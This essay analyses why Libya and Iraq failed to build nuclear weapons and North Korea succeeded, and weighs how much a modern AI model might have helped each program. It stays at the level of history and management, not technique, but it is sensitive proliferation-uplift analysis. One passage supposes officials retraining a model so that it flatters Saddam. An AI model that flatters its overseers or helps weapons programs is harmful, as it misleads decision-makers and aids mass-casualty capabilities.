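Khan had worked with centrifuge designs at Urenco, a European enrichment company, and taken plans to Pakistan. He later sold the technology abroad through a network of middlemen and workshops. Libya's package was nominally close to complete. It included a design that had worked elsewhere, the machines, a workshop and eventually weapon documents.

The design had problems before it reached Libya. Montgomery points out that Urenco had abandoned it before Khan stole it, and that Khan's plans were incomplete and inaccurate. The plans also did not explain why the designers chose particular materials, dimensions and tolerances, so a team whose local workshop cannot match a specification has no good way to tell whether the difference matters.

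Khan's design slowed even Pakistan itself. The country had been working on a simpler centrifuge and had to change all its enrichment plans when it switched. Montgomery cites an estimate by R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, that Pakistan took six years to complete its eventual centrifuge design, while countries that developed simpler machines of their own took two years on average.

A country with little industry might have been slower than average with any design, so the comparison does not prove that the stolen plans delayed Pakistan by four years. Haste was also partly to blame. Khan boasted that a country unable to make sewing needles had taken up one of the most difficult technologies by buying everything it needed on the open market. In an article for the Acronym Institute, Christopher Clary describes how the shortcuts taken in those early years harmed the machines. But Pakistan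 had a large team that worked on the problem for years and eventually succeeded, while Libya bought the same technology without such a team.

The purchases also exposed Libya's program. Khan's customers all used the same parts, so an agency that learned to recognize those parts in one country could look for them in others. American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya. In 2003 they followed a shipment from the factory that made it to a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, and had the shipment seized on its way to Libya. OODA Loop reports that the CIA had penetrated the factory and that satellites tracked the cargo to Dubai.

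Montgomery therefore counts the episode as a success for nonproliferation. That is fair for Libya, but only because Libya was so slow. The network had been dealing with Libya for more than a decade before Western agencies understood how much it was supplying, and a more capable customer might have had a working plant by then.

### Does outside help make a bomb more likely?

The best statistical evidence suggests that foreign help makes a state more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) studied every country from 1945 to 2000 and estimated how "sensitive assistance" affected a state's risk of acquiring them in a given year. He defines this as help with weapon design, a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or help building plants that could produce it. Twelve states received such assistance. Allowing for wealth, industry, rivalries and other factors,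 he found that it raised the risk of acquisition by 711%, to about eight times what it would otherwise have been. Among states that already had weapons programs, it raised the risk by 338%.

This seems to conflict with Montgomery's view that the states seeking help are often the least able to use it. In an earlier article, *Ringing In Proliferation* (2005), he concluded that Iran, North Korea and Libya had been unable to cut their development times significantly.

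The two positions are closer than they look, because in Kroenig's results help matters but does not make up for a missing industrial base. He also found that industrial capacity, which he measures by domestic steelmaking and a minimum level of electricity generation, raised the risk by 2,986%, to about 31 times that of an otherwise similar state without it. Together, his two estimates imply that a state without industry that gets help has only about a quarter of the risk of an industrial state that gets none (8 divided by 31). The fraction is about a sixth using his figures for states with active programs.

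Even this calculation may overstate the prospects of a country like Libya. Kroenig's model applies the same multiplier to every recipient, but Montgomery disputes that weak states benefit as much as strong ones. Only three of the nine states that acquired weapons in the period, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received sensitive assistance, which is too few to settle the dispute. The data also stop in 2000, three years after the date Kroenig gives for Libya's first assistance, so Libya's failure barely counts against his finding.

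The three successful programs, in Israel, China and Pakistan, also differed from Libya's because they received training or technicians along with the equipment. France built Israel's reactor and reprocessing plant, trained Israeli scientists and let Israeli observers attend French nuclear tests. The Soviet Union trained Chinese technicians. When China later supplied Pakistan with enrichment technology, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully working.

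Libya did not have this kind of government support. Kroenig lists Pakistan as its supplier, but the nuclear analyst David Albright, in a talk summarized in the Carnegie Endowment's *Parsing Hype* (2010), judged that Khan's centrifuge transfers to Libya, unlike those to North Korea, lacked high-level Pakistani backing. Khan's commercial network had little reason to keep experienced staff in Tripoli for years. If the presence of skilled people explains much of the benefit Kroenig measured, AI would reproduce that benefit only as far as it can do their work.

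### Perhaps Libya did not want it enough

Libya may instead have failed because its leaders were half-hearted, in which case its weak workforce was a result of that. Montgomery suggests the program may have been meant as a bargaining chip as much as anything else. There is good evidence that the leadership was ambivalent. Libya signaled to the United States as early as 1992 that it was willing to negotiate over its weapons programs. During the 1990s an influential faction came to believe that better relations with the West would do more for the regime's survival than a bomb, though hardliners and military leaders disagreed. Braut-Hegghammer and Perkovich describe the program as a hedge, an option the regime kept open without making it a priority.

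Libya's ambivalence explains well why the program ended. Libya raised the subject with American and British negotiators in March 2003, before the invasion of Iraq and months before the seizure of the *BBC China*. It wanted an end to sanctions in return.

The bargaining-chip explanation fits the previous three decades less well. A regime that wanted only a bargaining chip had no need to place the largest order in the network's history, and would have had more use for a program that foreigners could see than for a secret one. Gaddafi had also promised the scientists whatever resources they needed, yet the centrifuges still did not run, even though money and permission were available for long periods.

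Motive may have mattered most in what the regime chose not to do. According to the 2013 account, Libya did not invest in domestic expertise, which sounds like a choice, while according to the 2016 article, it was unable to educate enough scientists and engineers. Both could be true, because a more determined ruler might have protected the universities and the small group of returning students from the upheaval he was causing elsewhere. But that would have taken many years to produce a workforce, and greater determination in 1995 would have come too late to help with the machines that arrived in 1997.

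### What an AI adviser could have changed

If Libya in the 1990s had had a present-day AI model that would answer any question, the clearest benefit would have been in understanding its documents. In February 1991 Libya set up a scientific committee to evaluate Khan's drawings and advise the minister in charge. A good model could have helped the committee see sooner what was missing, and perhaps shown that the design was a poor choice for a country with so little industry. The IAEA noted with concern in 2008 that much of the network's sensitive information was in electronic form, which made it easy to copy and would now make it easy to give to a model.

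Yet Libya did have an expert adviser, a foreign centrifuge specialist who worked with its technicians for about ten years and left without producing a working machine. He was one man of uncertain competence, so a model with much broader knowledge might have done better. But he could handle the parts and show people what to do in the workshop, which a model cannot. His failure is strong evidence that Libya needed more than explanations.

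AI might have helped more with the routine breakdowns, such as blocked cooling pipes and unstable voltage. These are common problems with well-known solutions, and AI helps weak staff most with this kind of work. But Libya had the money to hire a competent maintenance engineer from almost anywhere, and the faults still persisted. This suggests that nobody was responsible for fixing them, or that nobody faced consequences for leaving them unfixed. Advice would not have changed that or made absent scientists come to work.

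Gaddafi faced the same difficulty. Braut-Hegghammer finds that he had no clear picture of how his scientists were performing, since he knew nothing about nuclear science and they passed on only selective information. He came to realize this and looked for ways around it, with mixed results. He could have used a model to work out which questions to ask, but its assessment would have depended on reports from the same scientists. Some officials also allegedly profited from the black-market purchases, which would have given them a reason to ignore a model's advice against buying.

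Libya took about 40 months, from June 1997 to October 2000, to test one centrifuge successfully. If AI had cut that to ten months, Libya would have had a working machine in the spring of 1998. That would have been valuable practice, but Libya was still waiting for its suppliers to deliver parts for the large plant. The parts did not begin to arrive in quantity until December 2002, and the rotating ones had still not come when Libya gave up its program a year later. Faster testing would have shortened the program only if it had let Libya order parts earlier or make the missing ones itself, and Libya had nobody to make them.

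An AI adviser would have done nothing about the parts trail, and it might have strengthened the faction that wanted to give up by showing how far away success was. Libya would most likely have understood its failures better and wasted less money, but still not have had a weapon by 2003. Its main constraint was a shortage of people able and willing to do the work, which arose because the state could not train or manage them.

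### The best case for an AI rescue

The strongest counterargument is that Libya chose the wrong way to get a bomb and AI could have put it on a better one. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) uses the history of about twenty national programs to argue that nearly all states could build basic centrifuges unaided. He adds that they would not need materials that export controls can stop. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp concludes that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, a level that many or most developing countries could now match.

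If a small team is enough, Libya's prospects look much better. It already had a few capable, foreign-trained scientists, and with AI they might have covered the specialties they lacked and avoided Khan's difficult design. A program that made its own simpler machines would not have had to wait for parts from workshops in a dozen countries, and it would have left intelligence agencies much less to track. AI could also have taught technicians for years, which matters more in a thirty-year program than in an eight-week laboratory trial.

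Each step of that argument depends on an assumption that was false in Libya or is still untested. It assumes that the team can do skilled work by hand or learn it from a model, but trials so far have found little evidence that people who lean on AI acquire skills they can use without it. It also assumes that Kemp's successful countries are a fair guide to a state as disorganized as Libya. Even a program with minimal resources needs a group of people who come to work and keep at one problem for several years, and Libya lacked such a group when it tried to develop a centrifuge in the 1980s, despite having a resident expert.

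The rulers must accept a slow domestic effort instead of an impressive purchase, and leave the team alone. Braut-Hegghammer notes in *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* that personalist leaders differ in how far they undermine their states, and that others may be more determined than Gaddafi was. A ruler who wrecked the ministries but protected one small technical group could satisfy this assumption.

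Finally, a working centrifuge is a long way from a weapon. The state would need thousands of them running reliably, a supply of uranium in the right form, and the ability to do the weaponization work, for which the IAEA found Libya unequipped. A small team might build a prototype with AI's help, but a plant needs operators, maintenance crews, reliable power and a steady supply of spare parts. Of all these assumptions, the one about the size of the design team is the most likely to come true as models improve, but better models will do much less to staff the plant.

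## Iraq: trained scientists under poor management

Unlike Libya, Iraq had many trained scientists and engineers, yet it did not build a bomb in nine years of secret work. When the Gulf War ended the program in early 1991, it had several thousand staff but had produced only micrograms of enriched uranium. These figures come from *Nuclear*, the 2004 report of the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion. If bad management wasted the work of capable people, Iraq is the best historical case for asking whether AI could do some of the managing.

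Estimates of the program's size vary widely, but even by the lowest cost estimate, Iraq was not short of money. Hymans puts the program's cost at roughly a billion dollars. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* gives an early estimate of about $5 billion and later ones of twice that. It also cites the weapons inspector David Kay, who told the US Senate in 1991 that the nuclear side alone employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers.

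### From a French reactor to a secret program

Saddam Hussein headed Iraq's Atomic Energy Commission from 1973 to 1979, before he became president, and used the position to buy foreign nuclear facilities. The best known was Osirak, a research reactor that France agreed to supply in 1976. Saddam told aides in private meetings between 1978 and 1981 that Iraq needed nuclear weapons to confront Israel. Osirak was a poor way to get them because Iraq would have had to misuse the reactor in front of IAEA inspectors and the French staff who managed it, as Bennett Ramberg explains in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*.

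The regime also arrested a senior scientist, Hussain al-Shahristani, in 1979 for alleged ties to a banned party. In 1980 it arrested another, Jafar Dhia Jafar, for complaining about al-Shahristani's arrest.

Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak in June 1981. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) concludes that the attack prompted a secret weapons program that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. Hymans adds that the attack angered Iraq's scientists, who responded enthusiastically when Saddam ordered them to build a weapon. In January 1982 the commission set up an office to enrich uranium, with no more than several hundred staff. Jafar became the program's scientific leader.

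In 1985 the leading scientists promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990 but did not say what it would be. They had put most of their resources into electromagnetic separation, an enrichment method that the United States had dropped soon after the Second World War, and had neglected the alternatives.

Two years later, in April 1987, Jafar presented the commission with a progress report that was much more detailed than usual and very bleak. Pilot trials were still not giving reliable results, and the program would miss its deadline. According to Braut-Hegghammer (2016), the first commissioner to speak asked whether anyone would report this to Saddam, and nobody did. The discussion lasted hours, and senior participants later called it the most stressful meeting of the program.

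When the scientists could no longer deny the delays, they blamed another agency, run by Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel. This was a blunder, because Saddam responded by putting Kamel in charge of the weapons program. Kamel took control in stages. The Iraq Survey Group lists seven organizational changes between April 1987 and November 1988, as teams formed, split off and moved between the commission and bodies under Kamel.

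Iraq's centrifuge work sped up after German engineers brought European designs to Baghdad in August 1988. By early 1991 Iraq was running a single centrifuge and building facilities for a small group of them. Libya later took longer than that to test one of the centrifuges it had received already assembled.

### How near Iraq was to a bomb

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash program to make a single weapon from reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards. The program made almost no progress. That autumn Kamel falsely told Saddam that Iraq was on the threshold of acquiring nuclear weapons. According to *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a 1998 digest by the Federation of American Scientists, inspectors found no sign that Iraq had ever produced more than a few grams of weapon-usable material.

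Historians disagree about what the longer program would have achieved without the war. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s. In her view, the reorganization was beginning to work, partly because Kamel ignored Saddam's rule against seeking help abroad. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* also expected a small arsenal by the mid-1990s.

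Hymans is much more skeptical. He thinks even the IAEA's estimate, which officials in Washington dismissed as too complacent, overstated Iraq's potential. He also objects to the question itself, because it assumes that Saddam did not invade Kuwait and still supported his scientists in 1990. Saddam invaded without waiting for a bomb, and when American bombing began, the regime kept its top nuclear workers inside their facilities as human shields. Hymans concludes that Saddam had basically given up on them.

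Braut-Hegghammer is probably right that Iraq was improving, because its program went from borrowed designs to a working centrifuge in two and a half years, which shows that its people could learn. But one working centrifuge and a few micrograms of product are far from a weapon. For a forecast of the mid-1990s to hold, a program with a record of missed promises would have had to build and run full-size plants roughly on time, so that forecast is better read as the earliest plausible date than as the likely one.

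### Whether Saddam interfered too much or knew too little

Hymans argues that the leadership wore down the scientists' early enthusiasm through a long series of distrustful, divisive and domineering actions. He judges Kamel most harshly. *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Hibbs, 2013), a Carnegie Endowment review of Hymans's book, summarizes the case that Kamel threw the organization into disorder, abruptly dropped electromagnetic separation in favor of centrifuges, exposed the program by buying from foreign black-market suppliers, and intimidated the scientists with unrealistic deadlines.

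The dates don't fit this account well. The program was already in crisis in April 1987, before Kamel took control of it. Gaurav Kampani, in the roundtable by McAllister and colleagues, points out that Saddam largely left the scientists alone between 1981 and 1987 and that they still produced little. Kampani blames Jafar, who compartmentalized information, restricted contact between colleagues and insisted on his own variation of a method that others had already proved. Kamel did not really drop electromagnetic separation either. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq began building a large plant for it in late 1987 and was still bringing the equipment into service when the war began.

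Hymans replied that Saddam "always had his fingers around his nuclear scientists' necks," even before Kamel made matters worse. The regime had already arrested Jafar for speaking up, which gave him and everyone around him good reason to hide bad news. Saddam could leave the scientists free to choose their methods and still make them afraid to admit a method was failing.

This is close to Braut-Hegghammer's explanation. Saddam, like Gaddafi, had weakened the state bodies that could have checked what his scientists told him. The scientists mostly ran the program without interference, but they were not always sure what they were supposed to do, and joked that they were working on "unclear physics." Competing agencies blamed one another for delays, and people spent days in meetings about who was at fault. Leaving the scientists alone would not have been enough to fix this, because they already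 had a fair amount of freedom between 1982 and 1987. They lacked anyone who could review their work honestly and act on the result.

Management does not explain everything, however. Kampani, who puts more weight on weak industry and scarce technical staff, asks why the same government succeeded with ballistic missiles and with chemical and biological weapons. The comparison is useful because the ruler was the same in every case, but the other programs were easier. Iraq built its longer-range missiles largely by modifying Soviet ones, for example, and had no comparable starting point for enriching uranium. A harder task needs more skilled people and better workshops as well as better management, so the comparison cannot show how much of the nuclear program's failure was due to management and how much to weak industry and scarce staff.

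The war with Iran, from 1980 to 1988, is another partial explanation. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq studied several enrichment techniques during the war but took serious steps to build a nuclear infrastructure only toward the end. Progress in the early years may therefore have been slow partly because Iraq had more urgent things to pay for.

### What Nie Rongzhen did in China

Hymans contrasts Iraq with China, which started its project in 1955 and tested a weapon in 1964, three years ahead of its original target. China was poor, isolated and in political turmoil, and Mao Zedong was at least as intrusive a ruler as Saddam. Hymans gives much of the credit to General Nie Rongzhen, who led the project and liked to say, "As a manager, I am a servant." Nie valued expertise above political reliability, which was unusual in Mao's China.

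The three years mattered a great deal. A competent manager who only met the target would have finished in 1967, a year after Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, during which the authorities sent many experts to do farm work. The staff of China's nuclear submarine project, which was still unfinished, were among them. Hymans thinks that if China had not had a bomb in 1966, it probably still would not have had one ten years later.

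Kampani instead thinks China succeeded because its scientists were more professional than Iraq's, since political leaders interfered even more in China's bomb project. He also notes that China's submarine-launched missile took nearly two more decades even after Mao, when institutions were stronger and foreign technology was easier to get. Hymans replies that Mao was competing with a faction around President Liu Shaoqi that favored orderly administration, and that the bomb project did best when Liu's faction was stronger. If Hymans is right, Nie needed powerful allies as well as talent. He also had staff trained by Soviet experts.

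Nie's most valuable work was political: he persuaded Mao, a dangerous ruler, to leave specialists alone. An AI model could have taken over some of Nie's paperwork, but it would have lacked the rank and connections he needed to influence Mao.

### What software could have managed in Iraq

No weapons program has publicly described using AI as a manager, so the argument must rest on the failures of earlier programs. Iraq's failures fall roughly into two groups, those of planning and checking, which software might have reduced, and those that depended on how powerful people behaved.

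| Period | What went wrong | What AI might have done | What would have stood in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982–87 | The scientists relied on one method and neglected others | Compared the options and questioned weak trial results | Jafar's authority over technical choices |
| 1985 | They promised a breakthrough without defining it | Proposed milestones that outsiders could check | The scientists' interest in staying vague |
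| 1987 | Officials hid a bleak report from Saddam | Summarized its findings for him | Their control over what reached him |
| 1987–88 | Teams moved repeatedly between organizations | Redrew schedules and tracked people and equipment | The rivalries behind the moves |
| 1990–91 | Saddam went to war, and Kamel exaggerated the program's progress | Shown that Kamel's claim was false | Saddam's other reasons for invading Kuwait |

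Scheduling and tracking are the easiest of these tasks for software. Today's models could maintain a plan for several thousand people, flag a late workshop, and identify which other teams would be delayed as a result. A shared record of who had delivered what might have ended some of the arguments that took up the scientists' time. But the record would have had to cross the barriers Jafar put up between teams, and the people who wanted those barriers would have decided what data the model could access.

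It would also have been a security risk. In September and October 1991, inspectors obtained a large cache of documents that gave them a comprehensive view of much of the program. A complete, searchable record of the project would have been even more useful to them or to a foreign spy.

AI could have helped Iraq more by checking results. An independent reviewer of the pilot trials might have seen well before April 1987 that electromagnetic separation was in trouble and told the scientists to put more effort into the alternatives. Current models are weak at diagnosing experiments, but a second opinion from outside Jafar's chain of command would still have been useful, and Iraq had enough trained people to act on it. In this respect, Iraq would have gained more from AI than Libya.

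Suppose Braut-Hegghammer is right, and take 1995 as the year when Iraq would have had its first weapon without the 1991 war. If an honest review had forced the changes of 1987 two years sooner, Iraq would have had a weapon in 1993, still two years after the war ended the program. To have one by early 1991, Iraq would have needed to save about four years by changing course in 1983, when the enrichment office was barely a year old and had few results to review. AI might also have shortened the later stages, so the review need not have saved all four years. But in those stages Iraq was mainly building plants and learning to run equipment, where AI saves less time. This rough calculation also assumes that foreign suppliers would have been just as helpful in the middle of the war with Iran.

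### An adviser that nobody can punish

The most hopeful argument for AI as a manager is that a model has no career to protect and can't be imprisoned. In April 1987 the bad news was on paper, in Jafar's report. With a model that had access to the commission's files, Saddam could have found the report and had it explained in plain language. He would probably have wanted such a model, because like Gaddafi he knew his scientists were reporting selectively. Braut-Hegghammer writes that he placed extra controls on them in response.

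This would probably have worked only once. After the first scientist got into trouble over a written report, the rest would have gone back to vague ones. A model could have compared their claims with purchases and instrument readings, which are harder to fake consistently, but the same staff would have had to connect the instruments and enter the data. The scientists would also have seen constant checking as a sign that their ruler did not trust them, and Hymans thinks such distrust drained their motivation in the first place.

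The officials who ran the model might also have made sure that it pleased Saddam. He knew nothing about nuclear science and could not have set up or tested a technical adviser. The job would most likely have gone to Kamel, who was willing to give his father-in-law a false report in 1990. Kamel's staff could have changed an open-weight model's behavior with further training, or shown any model only the encouraging documents. Saddam promoted officials who flattered him, so even without tampering he would probably have chosen a flattering model if he had several to pick from.

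Even a truthful model that Saddam believed might not have helped. When he did learn of the delays, he handed the program to Kamel, so learning of them in 1985 might simply have brought Kamel in two years earlier. That would have harmed the program if Hymans is right that Kamel strangled it, but saved time if Braut-Hegghammer is right that it began to recover under him. The centrifuge results favor her view, but the seven reorganizations and the threats make Hymans's understandable. Braut-Hegghammer herself reports that Kamel threatened to imprison anyone who deliberately caused delays, although he never carried out the threat.

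Software could not have kept the program's goals stable either. It could have made each reorganization less disruptive by redrawing plans in hours, but that might have encouraged Kamel to order more of them.

A smaller staff would not have solved the problem of fear, because the senior officials in one room could hide the 1987 report just by staying silent.

The invasion of Kuwait harmed the program more than any other decision. In the summer of 1990, an accurate forecast might have helped Saddam more than any technical advice, by showing him that he could have a bomb in perhaps five years if he avoided a war. If he had lost faith in his scientists after empty promises, as Hymans's account suggests, independent evidence of real progress might have made him more patient. But he would have had to trust the forecast and care more about the bomb than about Kuwait, and his treatment of the scientists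 during the war suggests that he did not.

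## North Korea: a poor state that succeeded

North Korea is far poorer than Libya or Iraq was, and one family has ruled it since its founding, yet it exploded its first nuclear device in October 2006 and now has dozens of nuclear weapons. It is the main counterexample to the view that poor states under personal rule fail to build the bomb. It is still adding to its arsenal, so AI could help it in ways that would have been no use to Libya or Iraq, which never built a weapon.

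### From Yongbyon to an arsenal

In the early 1960s North Korea asked the Soviet Union and China to help it build nuclear weapons. Both refused, though the Soviet Union trained North Korean scientists and helped with civilian nuclear work. By the end of the 1970s Kim Il Sung, the country's first ruler, had decided to build the weapons alone and ordered a reactor at Yongbyon that could produce plutonium. It was complete by the mid-1980s.

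North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not admit inspectors until 1992. The inspectors found that North Korea had tried to separate plutonium in three successive years and might have enough for one or two bombs. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil, two power reactors and better relations with the United States. That deal, the Agreed Framework, broke down in late 2002, and North Korea left the treaty and restarted the plants.

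North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, went badly. In *Assessing North Korean Nuclear Intentions and Capacities* (2008), Hymans reports that North Korea had told China to expect a yield of 4 kilotons (equal to 4,000 tons of TNT), but most estimates put the actual yield between 0.2 and 1 kiloton. No country's first test had ever been so weak. The second test, in 2009, yielded between 2 and 8 kilotons. In *Lessons learned from the North Korean nuclear crises* (2010), the nuclear scientist Hecker writes that this test removed any lingering doubt that North Korea could build a bomb. Four more tests followed, and the last, in September 2017, yielded well over 100 kilotons.

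By then North Korea had a second source of fissile material. Like Libya, it had bought centrifuge technology from the Khan network, but it moved quickly to make the parts at home. Montgomery thinks it was doing so by about 2009. He adds that the network did not speed up the first test, because that device used plutonium. The centrifuges later helped North Korea build a larger arsenal.

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that by January 2026 North Korea had assembled around 60 warheads and had enough fissile material for at least 90. SIPRI's estimate has grown by 10 warheads in a year and by 30 since 2023, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026). In August 2026 President Trump put the number at 57, and South Korea's defense minister replied that the usual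 estimate was 80 to 120. The minister later attributed his figure to a private research institute, Prokerala's *North Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026) reports. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2009, so all these figures are estimates made from outside the country.

### What Libya and Iraq did not have

| | Libya | Iraq | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
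| Length of effort | Over 30 years, often half-hearted | 9 years of secret work | 29 years from decision to first test, by Hymans's count |
| Main equipment | Bought abroad | Built at home, some of it to foreign designs | Mostly made at home |
| Trained staff | Very few | Many | About 250 sent to a Soviet institute; later numbers unknown |
| Attacks on the program | None | 1981 and 1991 | Considered by the United States in 1994, never carried out |

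The biggest difference was probably continuity. Three generations of the Kim family pursued the same goal at the same main site, while Iraq kept reorganizing its program. The Kims also paid for the program when they could barely feed the country. Hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps more, died in the 1990s famine, and in the same decade the regime adopted "military first" as its official ideology.

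Because North Korea's engineers made their own equipment, they had a better chance of repairing it and building more than Libya's did with equipment they had bought. They chose a type of reactor that needed few imports and worked largely from published information. Their early success shows that North Korea already had most of the information it needed in the 1980s.

It is harder to say whether the Kims protected their scientists from political interference. The program's results suggest they did, but nobody outside has seen how it is run. The published record contains one small hint, from civilian work. Two nuclear scientists at Kim Il Sung University have worked together on reactor fuel since 2005 and completed more than ten projects. Long, steady careers like theirs were rare in Gaddafi's Libya.

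Management may also matter less here than the fact that nobody stopped the program. North Korea could bombard Seoul in reply to any attack, and China resisted harsh sanctions for years. The United States considered bombing Yongbyon in 1994 but negotiated instead. North Korea had 29 years, compared with Iraq's nine, and even a badly run program may succeed with that much time.

### How well Hymans's theory survives

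Up to 2006, the theory fits North Korea well. Hymans counts three projects launched since 1970 as successes, and North Korea's was the slowest by 11 years. His 2008 article also lists blunders he expects from a ruler who manages badly. The regime built Yongbyon on a flood plain, and river water seeped into the basements. Storms in 1995 and 1996 knocked out the main power supply for months, the emergency generators failed, and equipment froze in winter. In spring 2007, technical faults often kept the reactor off while diplomats were pressing North Korea to shut it down.

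From this record, Hymans concluded that a North Korean arsenal "might never happen at all." He thought regimes of this type were bad at learning from mistakes, and he doubted that North Korea could recover from the failed test. Four years later, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, he still expected very slow progress at best. By then North Korea had conducted a second, stronger test and shown foreign visitors a centrifuge plant. Within another five years it had tested a weapon many times more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb. Although his theory was right about how long the first device would take, it badly underestimated the program's later progress.

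The theory could still hold if North Korea resembles China, where a well-run bomb project survived inside a badly run state. Hymans thought this unlikely because he could not imagine the Kims keeping their distance from the project as Mao had. Braut-Hegghammer instead classes North Korea as a strong state, so her account of Libya and Iraq does not apply to it. But a state that let so many of its people starve was strong only in some respects, and knowing that its program succeeded makes it easier to call the state strong.

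A simpler reading is that poor management makes a program slow and wasteful, and slow programs usually end because the ruler loses interest, money runs out or an enemy intervenes. None of those things happened in North Korea. If this reading is right, a program in a state with weak institutions can succeed if it has a determined ruler and a long uninterrupted period, and once it has a working device and its own factories, it may improve much faster than its early record suggests.

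### What holds the program back now

Judging by what North Korea is building, fissile material seems to be the main limit on its number of weapons. An IAEA report of August 2026, described in Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says*, found a new enrichment plant at Yongbyon with room for up to 28 centrifuge cascades, and an expanded annex operating at a second site, Kangson. ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) adds that workers put up the shell of another extension between mid-September and late October. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) also cites signs of expanded uranium mining and processing. A government short of money would be unlikely to expand every stage of production, from mining onward, if it already had all the material it wanted.

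SIPRI estimates that North Korea had assembled 60 warheads and had enough material for 90. If the 90 includes the 60, as seems likely, about a third of the material had not yet gone into weapons. Outsiders cannot tell whether North Korea is keeping some in reserve, waiting for new warhead designs, or running behind on assembly.

AI could raise output by helping staff plan maintenance, find the causes of breakdowns and keep plants running for more of the year, though it cannot mine uranium or make centrifuges. SIPRI's estimate of North Korea's arsenal has been rising by about ten warheads a year. If the supply of fissile material limits that growth and better maintenance raised production of the material by 10%, North Korea would gain roughly one extra warhead a year. The 10% is an invented figure, and real gains would be hard to estimate. In Dawn's *North Korea boosting ability to make nuclear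 arms*, IAEA director Rafael Grossi said that even the effect of a whole new plant is hard to calculate without a visit.

The new plants also need trained people, and the only public figures on North Korea's specialists are old and low. Hymans reports that of the roughly 250 North Koreans sent to the Soviet nuclear institute at Dubna during the Cold War, about 25 defended a thesis of any kind and two earned doctorates. Most of them must have retired by now, and North Korea has had decades to train successors at home. But a South Korean minister said in 2025 that the North was running four enrichment sites every day. Each new site draws experienced operators away from the others.

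AI probably has the most to offer North Korea, which has working plants, experienced operators and years of records. A model adapted to those records could help new operators learn from experienced ones, much as the customer-service assistant did for new agents. Libya had no successful operators to learn from. New operators would still need practice on the machines, and the records would have to have been kept honestly.

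Delivery systems look like less of a bottleneck. North Korea tested missiles more than 80 times between 2010 and 2017, and Kristensen and Korda describe a steady run of new, incrementally improved models, including the long-range Hwasong-20. They also list North Korea among the states trying to put several independently aimed warheads on one missile, a capability it has not yet fielded. AI could speed up the engineering calculations and the analysis of flight data. North Korea can then check the results with another launch, and it launched missiles on at least three occasions in August 2026 alone.

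North Korea cannot check its warhead calculations as freely. It has carried out six nuclear tests, the last nine years ago. In March 2026 Grossi said that the test site "remains prepared to support a nuclear test," according to the magazine India Strategic, so the obstacle to another test is more likely political than technical. AI could help scientists get more out of the data they have, but it would ease the shortage of test data less than North Korea's other limits. Six tests are very little to check a model against, and the further a new warhead departs from the ones North Korea has tested, the less its scientists can trust a calculation.

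Russia may end up helping North Korea more than AI does. An experienced missile engineer who comes to stay could teach North Korean engineers things they couldn't learn from an AI model. North Korea has sent Russia troops and artillery shells for the war in Ukraine, and observers believe it receives military technology in return. Asked about Russian help with the nuclear program, Grossi said the IAEA had not seen "anything in particular in that regard."

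### What is known of its AI research

North Korea has published research on AI for decades, but no public evidence shows that its weapons program uses AI. The best overview, 38 North's *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), draws on scientific journals and state media. The government founded an AI research institute in 2013, many universities have added AI programs since 2018, and companies advertise phones and security cameras that recognize faces. Rivalry between government agencies had held back the country's efforts to computerize, so in 2021 the institute became part of a ministry with more authority.

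The paper closest to nuclear weapons, published in 2022 by Ho Il Mun and So Chol, scientists at Kim Il Sung University, is about civilian power. It describes a method for arranging the fuel in a pressurized water reactor so that no part of it overheats. They used a genetic algorithm, a long-established technique that improves a solution by repeatedly combining and altering the best attempts so far, and reported that their version performed better than others in the literature. They modeled a reactor of the size North Korea was promised under the Agreed Framework but never received.

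38 North thinks the research deserves watching because the same researchers also study how fuel changes as a reactor burns it, which is relevant to plutonium production. That is a reason for caution, but reactor operators everywhere calculate these changes too.

The clearest military example is a war game, unrelated to nuclear weapons, described in another 2022 paper. In it, a program learns by trial and error, earning rewards for winning the battle, for the share of its artillery shells that hit the enemy and for how long it survives. 38 North calls such simulations embryonic and infers that they deal with small artillery battles.

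Both papers appeared before chatbots became common, so they are a poor guide to what North Korea can do in late 2026, but they do suggest that it has people who could run a downloaded open-weight model. The war-game paper's lead author also seems to have written a 2023 paper on transfer learning, which means adapting a trained model to a new purpose with a modest amount of new data. A program would need that skill to fit a public model to its own records. Sanctions make good chips hard to buy, though 38 North warns that researchers could rent computing power over the internet instead.

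### Whether a small arsenal gains more than a first-time seeker

A state with a small arsenal can benefit from almost any improvement because the rest of its program already works. If a plant runs more of the time, it yields more material, which North Korea can turn into weapons. In a first-time program, the same improvement is worth nothing unless every other step also succeeds. Using AI also adds little to North Korea's risks, because the country has no inspectors to hide from and its ruler has already decided to build weapons.

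These gains are reliable but fairly small. One more warhead a year would matter to military planners in Seoul and Washington, but it would change much less than another country's first bomb.

North Korea's history contains the best argument for the other side. By Hymans's count, the country decided to build a bomb in about 1977, 29 years before its first test. The Agreed Framework froze its plutonium plants for roughly eight years, from 1994 to 2002, which leaves about 17 working years before the freeze and four after it. If AI had saved at least four of those 21 working years, or 19%, North Korea could have tested a device before the freeze began, some 12 years earlier. A saving of 10% would have brought the test forward by only about two years.

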